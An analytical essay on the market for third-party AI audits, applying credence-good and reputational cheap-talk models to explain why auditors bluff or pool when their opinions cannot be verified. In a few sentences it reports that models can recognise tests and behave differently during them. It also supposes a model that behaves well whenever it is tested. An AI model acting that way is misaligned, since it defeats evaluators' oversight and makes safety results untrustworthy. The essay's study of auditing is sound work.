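# The market for third-party AI auditors when audit opinions cannot be verified

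## What an AI auditor sells and why buyers cannot check it

In a third-party AI audit, an outside person or organisation examines an AI system, or the company that develops it, and gives an opinion on whether the system is safe or whether the company's claims about it are true. Many people in the field call these outsiders evaluators or assessors. The work ranges from a few days of tests on one model to months of interviews and document review. Demand is growing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document at the White House promising, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

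The field's terms are not yet settled. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. They use "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation, and "assessment" for both verification and evaluation. An audit, in their definition, is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines evidence to assure other people. They reserve "frontier AI auditing" for work on the most capable systems in which the auditor has deep access to non-public information, and they write that this does not yet exist, although they count a few recent reviews as early examples of its lowest grade.

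Several groups may rely on an audit's result. The developer can use it to find faults before release, and later to show a court that it took reasonable care. A hospital or bank that wants to use the model can read the opinion instead of running tests it has no staff for. Insurers want the opinion to help them price risk, and regulators want it to help them enforce rules. Members of the public mostly want to know whether they should worry. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI who now runs a nonprofit institute that promotes AI audits, compared them in Fortune (2026) to the independent laboratory tests meant to keep a vacuum cleaner's batteries from catching fire. The comparison is imperfect because battery tests can easily be repeated. A laboratory can overheat a hundred identical batteries, and a rival laboratory can do the same the next week.

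### What an opinion contains

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, exclusions, conclusions, reasoning and level of assurance (how much confidence the auditor claims). They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, a small team works for a few weeks, mostly through the model's API, and takes most of the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues guess, with what they call very high uncertainty, that this costs $300,000 to $600,000. The second level takes months, adds internal documents and staff interviews, and might cost $1 million or more. At the upper two levels, auditors would try to rule out deliberate deception by the company, but nobody could do this yet when the paper appeared.

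One of their sample conclusions for the lowest level reads, in part, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". In another, for the second level, the auditors reproduce the company's own capability tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. Real reports vary a good deal because no common standard sets what evaluators must include, as those who spoke to NPR complained.

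An AI audit opinion combines findings that others can check with judgments that depend on the auditor's assumptions. Suppose an auditor reports that a model correctly answered 62 of 100 questions about laboratory procedure. A second auditor with the same model version, questions and settings can rerun the test and should get roughly the same score. Another person can also look up whether the company held the safety meeting its policy requires. But to conclude from the score that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the auditor has to make assumptions about who might misuse it, how much of the real work the questions capture and how long the safeguards would hold. Two auditors can agree on every score and still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and rerunning the test will not settle that disagreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar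 conclusions from the same evidence. That would be useful, but agreement would not show that the conclusions are right, because the auditors might share a mistaken assumption.

Most readers want the auditor's judgement, which is a non-verifiable opinion. They cannot check whether it is true when the auditor issues it, and perhaps never can. An auditor who searched badly can honestly report "no evidence" of a serious problem, and the worse the search, the less likely it is to find any. A clean opinion, one that reports no serious problem, may therefore result from a safe model or a poor search.

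### Why a reader cannot repeat the work

The most obvious obstacle to checking an audit is access. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of December 2025 most evaluators could use models only as ordinary customers do, and a select few had deeper access. To find out the worst a model could do, an auditor needs a version without its safety guardrails. A reader who tries to check the findings by asking the public version the same questions will mostly get refusals.

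Much of the evidence is also confidential, often for good reasons. If an auditor publishes the test questions, developers can train on them, deliberately or not, and the test no longer measures what it was meant to. In biology, the answers themselves may be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that the company's board, its relevant executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report, while outsiders, who have the most reason to doubt the company, receive only a summary.

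An accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers adjust the instructions a model runs under, the filters around it and the tools it can use, sometimes without changing the model itself. Any of these adjustments can alter what a user can get from the model. A conclusion can also be accurate about one system but misleading about the company, if the auditor examined the well-guarded public product but not a riskier internal model. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error.

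When a harm is rare, buyers learn little about an audit's quality by waiting to see what happens. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster in the year after its release. An auditor who calls it safe will look right 99 times in 100, even without having examined it. An auditor who correctly warns of the danger will usually look like an alarmist.

Finally, test results may be a poor guide to how a system behaves in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, an evaluation researcher at Stanford, said that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that they are becoming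 so good at this that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them in conditions that seem unobserved. The tests still have some value. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an association of evaluators, counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has, but outsiders have difficulty knowing which results deserve that confidence.

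### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when buyers can learn their quality. Clothes are a search good, because a shopper can inspect a jacket before paying. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. Both examples appear in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). Phillip Nelson drew this distinction in 1970, and Darby and Karni added credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Even after consuming a credence good, the buyer may not know what the seller provided or whether it was needed. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

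Some parts of an audit can be checked. Anyone can look up the auditor's name and the published scope in advance, and the developer's engineers can reproduce and fix a flaw that the auditor points out. But the central judgement about danger is a rather extreme credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't reliably judge even after buying it. A car owner can at least see whether the car runs after a repair, while someone who relies on an opinion about a rare catastrophe may go years without seeing any sign of whether the audit was good.

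Sellers of credence goods sometimes take advantage of buyers. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a field experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 50 of them recommended treatment. The experimenters could count the bad recommendations only because they already knew that the patient needed no treatment, and nobody has equivalent knowledge about a new AI model.

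*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) shows that prices alone can keep experts honest if customers are alike, if customers who get a diagnosis go through with the same expert, and if either customers can verify which service was performed or the expert is liable for a cheap service that fails to solve the problem. When customers can verify the service, for example, competition pushes experts to earn the same margin on cheap and expensive repairs, so they have no reason to recommend the wrong one. The model covers experts in general, but for AI audits the requirement of verifiability or liability looks hardest to meet. Readers seldom see the auditor's work, and liability requires that a harm occur and that a court trace it to something the auditor missed. Brundage and colleagues also expect that auditors, who have far less capital than developers,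 might respond to heavy liability by turning down the riskiest systems.

### Reputation, pooling and separation

Buyers who cannot check an audit opinion have only the auditor's reputation to go by. In economic models, that reputation is the probability that clients and the public assign to the auditor being competent or, in some models, honest. A competent auditor is one who can find out as much about a system as present methods allow. Those methods are limited, so even a competent auditor will sometimes be wrong.

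People revise this probability by Bayes' rule. They take the chance they gave each type of auditor beforehand, multiply it by the chance that such an auditor would have produced what they have just seen, and rescale so that the results add up to one. Suppose the public starts at 50%, a competent auditor answers a certain kind of question correctly 90% of the time, and an incompetent one 60%. A later result then shows that the auditor was right. The new reputation is

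(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60.

If the auditor had been wrong, the same calculation with 0.1 and 0.4 would give 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20. A mistake lowers the auditor's reputation more than a success raises it, because both types are right more often than not.

The rule has less evidence to use when harms are rare. If a competent auditor is right 99.5% of the time and one who calls everything safe is right 99% of the time, a year without a disaster raises the auditor's reputation from 50% to just over 50.1%. If no later result arrives, the public can judge the auditor only by the opinion. If both types also issue clean opinions equally often, those equal rates cancel in the rule and the reputation stays at exactly 50%.

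Economists call it pooling when auditors of different types behave alike, so buyers cannot tell from their opinions who is competent. Under separation, each type behaves differently and an observer can tell them apart. Either can be an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies and beliefs where nobody gains by changing only their own strategy.

A pooling equilibrium can arise if the public assumes that any auditor who raises an alarm is incompetent. A competent auditor who finds a real danger then loses reputation by reporting it, and if no later result will vindicate the warning, an auditor who cares only about reputation keeps quiet. The incompetent auditor also keeps quiet, so the public never sees a case that would change its mind. To separate themselves, competent auditors need to do something too risky for incompetent ones, such as predicting exactly which safeguard will fail a public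 test due next month.

### Cannot tell, does not try, does not say

An auditor may give a dangerous model a clean opinion because the auditor cannot detect the danger, does not look for it, or finds it and does not report it. People often call all three "bad auditing", and a reader who sees only the opinion usually cannot tell them apart.

An auditor who cannot find the answer may lack skill, or the answer may be beyond what anyone can find out. Other auditors have the skill but are tempted to skimp on the work because nobody can see their effort. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention hidden ability and hidden effort in a footnote and set both aside as less specific to credence goods, so their model is mostly about experts who know the answer and exploit that knowledge. The dentist experiment has a similar gap, since some of the 50 dentists may have misread the patient's teeth in good faith but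 are counted together with those who lied.

An auditor's circumstances can also make its work look lazy. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, while a voluntary standard for evaluators says independent work often needs at least 20. Without that disclosure, an outsider could not have told whether the work was limited by time or by carelessness.

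An auditor who finds a problem may soften it in the report or leave it out. Developers have substantial influence over what evaluators publish. Brundage and colleagues point out that even when an auditor's fee does not depend on the findings, the auditor may suspect that the next contract does.

The right remedy depends on why the audit fails. Training and accreditation might help an auditor who lacks the skill to judge the system. An independent repeat of the measurements might catch one who does not try, and a guaranteed right to publish could free one who does not report what they find. Paying an incompetent auditor from a neutral fund makes their opinion independent but does not fix the incompetence.

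Advocates of private auditing have long expected reputation to do much to keep auditors honest. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) argues that outside auditors "can help verify claims about AI development" if they have enough information and if their reputation and professional standing give them strong reasons to tell the truth. As evidence that reputation helps, it cites financial accounting, where firms prefer credible auditors. It also acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified, and asks governments and civil society to help hold auditors to account. Reputation can keep auditors honest only if good work improves it and bad work damages it, but when an audit opinion cannot be verified, the people judging the auditor cannot tell whether the work was good.

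## When no later result arrives, skilled and unskilled auditors say the same thing

*I Don't Know* (Matthew Backus and Andrew Little, 2020) models an expert who advises a decision maker, wants to look competent and may not know the answer. Its running example is a scientist who tells an environmental agency whether a chemical is harmful. The paper does not discuss AI or audits, so what follows extends its model to AI auditors.

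### The model

In the audit version, the unknown fact, which economists call the state, is whether an AI system is safe or dangerous. Before any audit, everyone assigns probability p1 to the system being safe. The auditor is competent with probability pg (the g stands for "good"). The probability that present methods can answer the question is pe. Backus and Little call answerable questions "easy", hence the e, but an easy question may still take a skilled team months. The main assumption in *I Don't Know* is that an auditor learns the state if the auditor is competent and the question is answerable, and otherwise learns nothing about it.

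Suppose, for illustration, that p1 is 0.8, pg is 0.6 and pe is 0.5. An auditor can be in one of four situations.

| Situation | What the auditor knows | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetent | Nothing about the system | 40% |
| Competent, question unanswerable | That nobody can tell at present | 30% |
| Competent, question answerable, system safe | That it is safe | 24% |
| Competent, question answerable, system dangerous | That it is dangerous | 6% |

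In the model, 70% of auditors have no answer, and three in seven of those are competent. Auditors in the model also know whether they are competent, which is a strong assumption for AI, where an auditor may sincerely believe in a weak test.

The auditor gives an opinion, and a decision maker, say a regulator, acts on it by choosing a number a between 0 (block the system) and 1 (allow unrestricted release). The quality of the decision is

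v = 1 − (a − ω)²

where ω is 1 if the system is safe and 0 if it is dangerous. The regulator does best by setting a equal to the probability that the system is safe. With no useful audit that means a = 0.8, and the average quality is 0.84. If a bluffing auditor persuades the regulator to allow unrestricted release, the average falls to 0.80.

Finally, the public forms a view of the auditor, whose payoff is

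u = πg + γv

Here πg is the auditor's reputation after the opinion, which represents future work, and γ is the weight the auditor puts on the quality of the decision. Backus and Little (2018), in a working-paper version of *I Don't Know*, quote Michael Lewis's account of Daryl Morey's job interview at the consultancy McKinsey. The interviewers told Morey that he was not certain enough in his opinions and that clients paying five hundred thousand dollars a year expected certainty.

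The regulator wants auditors who know the answer to report it and the rest to write "I don't know". Backus and Little call this an honest equilibrium and prove that no other kind of equilibrium leads to decisions as good. With the numbers above, the average decision quality would be 0.888.

### Why the opinions carry no information

Suppose that the auditor cares only about reputation, so γ is zero, and that no later result ever arrives, which Backus and Little call "no validation". The public can then judge the auditor only by the opinion, so the auditor's payoff is the reputation that the public attaches to that opinion. An auditor who has discovered a danger therefore gets the same payoff from writing "safe" as one who has discovered nothing.

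Honesty cannot last under these conditions. If all auditors were honest, only competent ones would ever write "safe" or "dangerous", so either word would raise an auditor's reputation to 1. The reputation of those who wrote "I don't know" would fall to the competent share of auditors without an answer:

pg(1 − pe) / (pg(1 − pe) + 1 − pg) = 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43.

An auditor without an answer therefore gains 0.57 by bluffing, and nobody can ever expose the bluff.

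To find out what auditors end up doing instead, Backus and Little add a rule that auditors with identical incentives must behave identically. Here all four situations give auditors the same incentives, so they issue each possible opinion at the same rate in all four. These equal rates cancel when the public applies Bayes' rule, so the auditor's reputation stays at 60%, the public still puts the probability that the system is safe at 80%, and the regulator does what it would have done without an audit. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium.

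Babbling auditors need not all use the same word. They might all write "safe", or each might write "safe" nine times in ten and "dangerous" otherwise, as long as the choice has nothing to do with what they know. The public distrusted alarms in the earlier example of pooling, but babbling does not require this. Under Backus and Little's rule, an unexpected "dangerous" does not change the auditor's reputation. The auditor neither gains nor loses by raising an alarm, and the public has no reason to believe it.

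The result also holds when competence is a matter of degree. In *Supplemental Information for "I Don't Know"* (2020), Backus and Little let incompetent experts sometimes learn the answer, and then let both skill and difficulty vary continuously. The experts still babble when there is no validation and they do not care about the decision.

Competent auditors cannot fully distinguish themselves by explaining why they have no answer. Suppose they responded to an unanswerable question with "nobody can tell yet", while incompetent auditors wrote "I can't tell, but somebody better might". The regulator would choose the same policy after either statement, because neither gives it any information about the system. But auditors who wrote "nobody can tell yet" would earn the better reputation, so the incompetent ones would write it too. Backus and Little show that, for this reason, no equilibrium of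 their model fully separates the two types.

### How much depends on the Markov refinement

The rule about identical incentives is a refinement, an extra condition that rules out some equilibria. The usual standard for games like this, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, lets two auditors with identical incentives behave differently. It requires only that everyone does as well as they can given their beliefs, and that those beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

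Backus and Little adapt their refinement from the Markov restriction in repeated games, under which players ignore any part of the past that no longer affects their payoffs. In their version, experts cannot base their opinions on private information that makes no difference to their payoffs, which would usually include what they had for breakfast. Readers cannot infer anything about such information from an opinion, even an unexpected one.

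When γ is zero, however, the rule treats a discovered danger much like an irrelevant fact. Backus and Little admit that the premise is extreme and say that an extreme prediction should therefore not be surprising.

Without the refinement, full honesty is impossible for the reason given above, but opinions can be informative. In one perfect Bayesian equilibrium, auditors who know the answer report it and the rest guess, writing "safe" 80% of the time and "dangerous" 20%. A "safe" opinion then raises the public's confidence that the system is safe from 80% to 86%, and a "dangerous" one lowers it to 56%.

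In another equilibrium, auditors sometimes admit ignorance. Competent auditors always tell the truth, and with these numbers they write "safe" in 40% of audits, "dangerous" in 10% and "I don't know" in 50%. Incompetent auditors choose among the three reports at random, in the same proportions. Confidence that the system is safe then rises to 92% after "safe" and falls to 32% after "dangerous", so the public learns a good deal about AI systems.

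In both equilibria, the auditor's reputation is 60% after every opinion, so the opinions still reveal nothing about which auditors are skilled. Backus and Little show that this must happen. If one opinion earned a better reputation than another, every auditor who cared only about reputation would write the better one. All the opinions in use must therefore earn the same reputation, and because reputations must average to the starting 60%, each must equal 60%.

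Backus and Little distrust these equilibria because competent auditors tell the truth in them only because they are indifferent between opinions. Suppose each auditor slightly preferred some opinions to others, for reasons unrelated to skill or to what the audit found. Auditors with the same incentives would then give each opinion as often as one another, and babbling would return. I find this a fair reason to doubt that the informative equilibria would last, although real auditors may well slightly prefer to tell the truth.

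If auditors care only about reputation, their opinions alone reveal nothing about who is competent, with or without the refinement. The refinement does determine whether those opinions reveal anything about the system.

### An auditor who also cares about the decision

Most auditors presumably would rather not help to release a dangerous system. Even if this concern is tiny, it makes informative opinions possible under the refinement. If the regulator takes opinions seriously, an auditor who has found a danger slightly prefers to say so, because the warning leads to a better decision and does not hurt the auditor's reputation. Babbling remains an equilibrium, since an auditor who is ignored cannot improve the decision. But Backus and Little show that when γ is very small, there is also an equilibrium in which informed auditors report what they know and the rest guess. The average quality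 of the decision is then about 0.854, slightly better than the 0.84 without an audit and well below the 0.888 under honesty.

Getting auditors to admit ignorance takes much more. For an auditor without an answer, bluffing "safe" when the public expects honesty gains 1 − 0.43 = 0.57 in reputation. It lowers the expected quality of the decision from 0.84 to 0.80, a loss of 0.04. Honesty therefore requires a γ of at least 0.57/0.04, or about 14. In general, Backus and Little find that the threshold is

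γ ≥ (1 − pg) / [(1 − pg·pe)(1 − p1)²]

and that below it, in any equilibrium other than babbling, auditors without an answer always guess.

The threshold depends heavily on how likely the system is to be safe. If safe and dangerous are equally likely, it is about 2.3. If 99% of systems are safe, it is over 5,700, because the regulator would have allowed nearly unrestricted release anyway, so a baseless "safe" opinion hardly changes the decision.

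That last figure exaggerates the problem for AI, because the formula for v treats blocking a safe system as just as bad as releasing a dangerous one, and few people think that about catastrophes. If 80% of systems are safe, as in the earlier case, but releasing a dangerous system counts as ten times worse than blocking a safe one, the threshold drops from about 14 to 2.5. An unskilled auditor is then tempted to bluff by saying "dangerous" instead of "safe", since a cautious regulator would have restricted the system anyway.

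How much auditors care about the outcome is an empirical question. Backus and Little expect most big policy questions to affect an expert's life much less than the expert's career. An AI catastrophe might be different, since the auditor could be among its victims. But that risk is a reason for honesty only to the extent that the auditor's opinion could change the outcome, so auditors who expect the developer to release the system regardless have little reason to harm their reputation by being honest.

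If γ exceeds the threshold, opinions start to reveal competence. An auditor who gives a definite answer must be competent, while the reputation of one who writes "I don't know" drops to 43%. Competent auditors who face unanswerable questions still look exactly like incompetent ones, so answering honestly hurts their reputation.

### Who would pay for skill?

Backus and Little take the share of competent auditors as given. In a real market, auditors decide how much to spend on becoming competent, by hiring biologists or security researchers, building new tests, or training staff. Pooling removes the financial reason to spend that money.

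Suppose the fee for an audit is 100 and competence costs the auditor 20 per audit. If no opinion changes an auditor's reputation, competent and incompetent auditors can charge the same fee, so the incompetent auditor keeps 100 and the competent one keeps 80. Raising all fees to 200 would not close this gap, because the incompetent auditor would then keep 200 and the competent one 180.

The loss to the public depends on the equilibrium. In the babbling equilibrium, skill is wasted because no auditor's knowledge reaches the regulator. In the guessing equilibrium, skill has some value. The average quality of decisions is 0.854 when 60% of auditors are competent, and would be 0.88 if all were. If no auditor paid for skill, the average would fall to 0.84, the same as without audits. Auditors bear the whole cost of acquiring skill, although its benefit goes to the public.

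If the public realises that no auditor has a reason to invest, it will also lower its estimate of pg. Fees may then fall for all auditors, including the few who did spend the 20.

Some auditors will invest in skill anyway. Many people who go into AI safety care about the work, which in the model means a higher γ. Skill may also save time or help find faults that the developer's engineers can confirm and fix, and the developer then has reason to pay more for it. But a developer values skill at finding the faults it wants to fix, which may not be the skill the public needs. Auditors can also spend money visibly, for example on a well-equipped laboratory, but this helps only if incompetent auditors would find it too expensive to do the same.

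### But auditors show their evidence

One objection to applying Backus and Little's model is that its experts engage only in what economists call cheap talk, statements that anyone can make and that prove nothing. Besides writing "safe" or "dangerous", an AI auditor can publish test scores, describe its methods and hand over logs, so readers can check part of its opinion straight away.

I think the objection is right, but it applies only where competent auditors produce evidence that incompetent ones rarely can. Suppose competent auditors run a standard test correctly 95% of the time and incompetent ones 90%. A correct run raises an auditor's reputation from 60% to just over 61%. Now suppose competent auditors find a way around a model's safeguards that others can reproduce in half of comparable audits, and incompetent ones do so in only 5%. Finding one raises the auditor's reputation from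 60% to about 94%, and failing to find one lowers it to 44%.

Evidence of danger can therefore identify good auditors even when nobody learns whether the system would have caused a disaster. Evidence of safety is a much weaker sign of skill. An auditor who finds no way around the safeguards can list every attack the team tried, but an incompetent auditor can also write a list, and readers lack much of the skill needed to judge whether it covers the right attacks. So the pooling result applies mainly to clean opinions. It also applies to warnings whose evidence the auditor must keep confidential from the public, though the developer may still learn that the auditor is good.

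Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. This would expose invented scores and careless measurement, but it would be less useful when both auditors trust the same weak test. Measuring how often auditors agree would not help if skilled and unskilled auditors alike call every system safe, because they would then always agree.

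*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) offers a more hopeful result. It applies its model to chatbots and news media, but the model also fits a hospital that has run a few tests of its own and must choose between two auditors. In the model, a judge hears from two speakers. One knows the truth, a number between −1 and 1, and the other is a quack. The judge has a private reading of the number that may be off by up to a known margin. If only one speaker's number falls within that margin of the judge's reading, that speaker is the expert. If both do, the judge can't tell them apart and leans towards the more extreme number.

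The judge keeps the expert honest by rewarding extreme claims that pass the check. Numbers near the middle are more likely to pass, so if the judge broke ties by tossing a coin, the quack would report a number near the middle and the expert would be tempted to do the same. With the reward for extreme claims, the expert does best by telling the truth.

Even a poor check is useful in this model. With a margin of 1, half the width of the range, the judge identifies the expert with certainty a third of the time and picks correctly two thirds of the time. With a margin of 0.5, those figures rise to about 58% and 79%.

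Hörner and Onuchic's result is less pessimistic than the earlier ones partly because their speakers want the judge to choose them, while Backus and Little's expert wants a high reputation. Auditors probably want both. But the result's conditions are hard for AI audits to meet. Two auditors have to examine the same system, and the reader has to choose between them and know something about the point in dispute. A hospital might have a rough idea of how often a model gives bad medical advice, but it is unlikely to know roughly how likely the model is to help somebody build a weapon. The expert in Hörner and Onuchic's main model also always knows the answer. If present methods cannot answer the question, a competent auditor has no true answer to report, and the reader's rough check gives that auditor no advantage over an unskilled one.

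## Which later results separate skilled from unskilled auditors

An audit opinion that nobody can check when it is published may become checkable later. The public may learn whether the opinion was right, for example when a system that the auditor called safe causes a disaster. Backus and Little call this state validation. The public may also learn whether a competent auditor could have known the answer, for example when researchers show that no test available at the time could have settled the question. They call this difficulty validation. Their model is about experts who advise governments, so what follows again extends it to AI audits.

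This section uses the example from the last section, in which 60% of auditors are competent, current methods can answer half of the questions, and everyone starts out 80% confident that the system is safe. Auditors care about their reputation and only very slightly about the regulator's decision.

### Learning whether the system was safe

Backus and Little prove that bluffing doesn't stop even if the public learns whether the system was safe before judging the auditor, and so can see when a bluffer was wrong.

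If the public expects honesty, "I don't know" earns a reputation of 0.43, the competent share of auditors without an answer. An auditor who guesses "safe" instead will be right 80% of the time, and the public will then take the auditor for a competent one who knew. The other 20% of the time the public realises that the auditor was guessing. But competent auditors who face an unanswerable question have the same reason to guess as incompetent ones, so a wrong guess also leaves the auditor at 0.43. On average, guessing earns

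0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.43 ≈ 0.89,

which is more than twice what honesty earns.

The public treats wrong guesses mildly because of the Markov refinement, the rule that auditors with identical incentives behave identically. Without that rule, the public could take any wrong guess as proof of incompetence. Guessing "safe" would then earn 0.8 on average, still far more than 0.43, so honesty fails in this example with or without the refinement.

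Apart from babbling, the model has one equilibrium under state validation, in which auditors who know the answer report it and the others guess. If the prior probability of safety is at least 1/(1 + pg·pe) (about 77% here), every auditor without an answer guesses "safe".

The public then learns little about which auditors are skilled. If the system turns out to be safe, every auditor called it safe, and each keeps a reputation of 60%. If it turns out to be dangerous, the 30% of auditors who knew warned of it, and their reputation rises to 100%. The reputation of the other 70% falls to 43%, including that of competent auditors who could not have known. Averaged over safe and dangerous systems, competent auditors end up with a reputation of 62% and incompetent ones with 57%.

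State results help the regulator considerably more. No auditor bluffs by writing "dangerous", so the regulator can fully believe a warning. Average decision quality rises to 0.881, from 0.854 when no later result arrives. It would be 0.888 if every auditor were honest.

### Learning whether anyone could have known

When a question is unanswerable, a competent auditor is no better than an incompetent one at guessing whether the system is safe, but only the competent auditor knows that the question is unanswerable. Backus and Little's main positive result is that the public can use this difference.

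Suppose the public later learns only whether the question was answerable. A competent auditor without an answer can safely write "I don't know", because the public will learn that nobody could have known. An incompetent auditor risks being exposed either way. Writing "I don't know" proves incompetence if the question was answerable. If it was not, any definite answer proves incompetence, even one that happens to be correct, because a competent auditor would not have claimed to know.

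If the public expects honesty, an incompetent auditor who writes "I don't know" keeps a reputation of 0.6 when the question was unanswerable and falls to 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.3. Guessing earns 1 when the question was answerable and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. Full honesty therefore requires that

pe ≤ pg / (1 + pg) = 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375.

Half of the questions are answerable in the example, so incompetent auditors sometimes bluff. They do so just often enough to make bluffing and admitting ignorance equally attractive. In general they write "I don't know" with probability

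(1 − pe(1 + pg)) / (1 − pg),

which is one half here. They write "safe" 40% of the time and "dangerous" 10%, while competent auditors always tell the truth.

An auditor then gets a reputation of 75% for giving a definite answer to an answerable question or saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and zero for any mismatch. Competent auditors never make a mismatch, while incompetent ones do half the time, so their reputation averages 37.5%.

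The answerable share in the example is only just high enough to support this equilibrium. Backus and Little's main proposition guarantees the equilibrium if the share is at least 2p1 − 1, or 60% here. The example falls short of that but meets the exact condition, which they derive in their supplement and which requires only about 47%. Below that share, an auditor who knows that the system is safe would prefer to write "dangerous", because the rarer opinion would bring a slightly better reputation.

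The auditors also care slightly about the decision. If they did not care at all, they would reveal something about whether the question was answerable but nothing about whether the system was safe.

Under difficulty validation, if 60% of auditors are competent, the incompetent ones always bluff once more than 62.5% of questions are answerable, so saying "I don't know" proves that an auditor is competent. Better testing methods can also make decisions worse. When 37.5% of questions are answerable, all auditors are honest and the average quality of decisions is 0.876. When methods improve so that half are answerable, incompetent auditors start to bluff and the average drops to 0.869.

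That is also lower than the 0.881 under state validation. Difficulty results show much more clearly who is skilled, but in this example they allow false alarms, and four in ten "dangerous" opinions come from auditors who know nothing about the system.

### Learning both

If the public learns both facts, a guess of "safe" pays off only when the question was answerable and the system was safe. Where the public expects honesty, guessing then earns 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 instead of 0.5. "I don't know" still earns 0.3, so adding the state result halves the gain from guessing, from 0.2 to 0.1. Backus and Little show that full honesty is now possible if

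pe ≤ pg / (pg + p1) = 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 0.43.

The example still narrowly misses this limit. In the solved model, incompetent auditors guess in 28% of audits, down from 50%. When they guess, they always say "safe", because "dangerous" would be right too rarely to be worth the risk.

The table compares the four cases, leaving babbling aside.

| What the public later learns | Average reputation, competent auditors | Average reputation, incompetent auditors | Average quality of decisions |
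|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% | 0.854 |
| Whether the system was safe | 62% | 57% | 0.881 |
| Whether the question was answerable | 75% | 38% | 0.869 |
| Both | 78% | 34% | 0.885 |

Whether state or difficulty validation is more useful depends on how many questions are answerable. With no later result, auditors must put a weight of about 14 on good decisions before all of them admit ignorance, as the last section showed. State validation lowers that weight to about 11, difficulty validation to 5, and both together to 2.5. If 80% of questions were answerable, however, the weight would be about 15 under state validation and 17 under difficulty validation. An incompetent auditor who admits ignorance can normally pass for a competent one who faced an unanswerable question. A difficulty result shows whether the question was answerable, so when most questions are, it will probably expose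 the incompetent auditor. Backus and Little note that difficulty validation can then discourage honesty even more than having no later result.

### What these results would be in an AI audit

An auditor might report in February that a model cannot help anyone break into hospital networks, and criminals might then use it to do so in September. The attack would show that the opinion was wrong, but whether it reflects on the auditor would depend on how the criminals did it. If they used a trick researchers had published in January, a competent auditor should have tried it, so the public would learn both that the model could help with such attacks and that this was not hard to detect. If they needed a tool built in July, perhaps no auditor could have foreseen the attack.

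A repeat test can show whether an audited model was dangerous without waiting for a disaster. Someone has to keep the audited version, with its settings and safeguards, so that another team can test it later with better methods. If that team finds a danger using techniques the auditor had available, the auditor could have found it too. If the team needed new techniques, the result shows only that the audit opinion was wrong. A repeat test that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the second team may have missed the same danger.

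Researchers can sometimes show that a test could never have settled the question. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. An auditor who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, so those attempts can't support a clean opinion. Anyone who knows the number of attempts can work this out without waiting for harm to occur. But a test that was too small doesn't prove that the question was unanswerable. If it was possible to make 10,000 attempts, a competent auditor would have made them. A difficulty result in Backus and Little's sense requires showing that no available test would have worked, for instance because the model recognised every kind of test and behaved well during it.

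What an auditor can find also depends on their time and access. A question may be answerable in 20 working days but not in four. If the public judges a four-day audit by what a longer one could have found, it will blame skilled auditors for missing problems they didn't have time to find.

Experts can judge how difficult a question is without waiting for later events. Backus and Little suggest peer review, in which other experts judge whether a method could work but don't attempt the question themselves. They also suggest asking some experts only whether the evidence is solid. A regulator could ask a second auditor whether ten days of access would be enough to answer a given question, which should cost much less than a second audit.

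The second auditor may be unskilled too, or reluctant to embarrass a colleague. The method also fails where incompetent auditors can tell which questions are answerable. If the whole field has publicly said that nobody can test for some danger, an incompetent auditor can repeat this and look as wise as a competent one.

### Auditors who are unsure of their own skill

Backus and Little's experts know whether they are competent, and they learn either the truth or nothing. Real auditors are more likely to have some evidence and be unsure how good it is. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies experts of this kind, such as stock analysts and business consultants. The expert sees a signal that may be misleading, does not know how accurate their signals tend to be, and sends a report. The public always learns the truth afterwards and compares it with the report.

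The simplest version has two possible states and two possible signals. Let r be the probability that an average expert's signal is right. An expert reports honestly only if the public's prior probability of each state lies between 1 − r and r.

Take an example from the first section, in which half of the auditors are competent and right 90% of the time, while the rest are right 60% of the time. The average, r, is 75%. The public is 80% confident that a system is safe, but an auditor's tests point to danger. The auditor's own probability that the system is safe is now

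(0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) ≈ 0.57.

This auditor puts the chance of danger at 43%. A correct opinion will raise the auditor's reputation from 50% to 60%, and a wrong one will lower it to 20%. Writing "safe" therefore gives an expected reputation of 43% and writing "dangerous" gives 37%, so the auditor writes "safe". The regulator never learns that a well-informed person saw a 43% chance of danger, a risk high enough to stop most releases.

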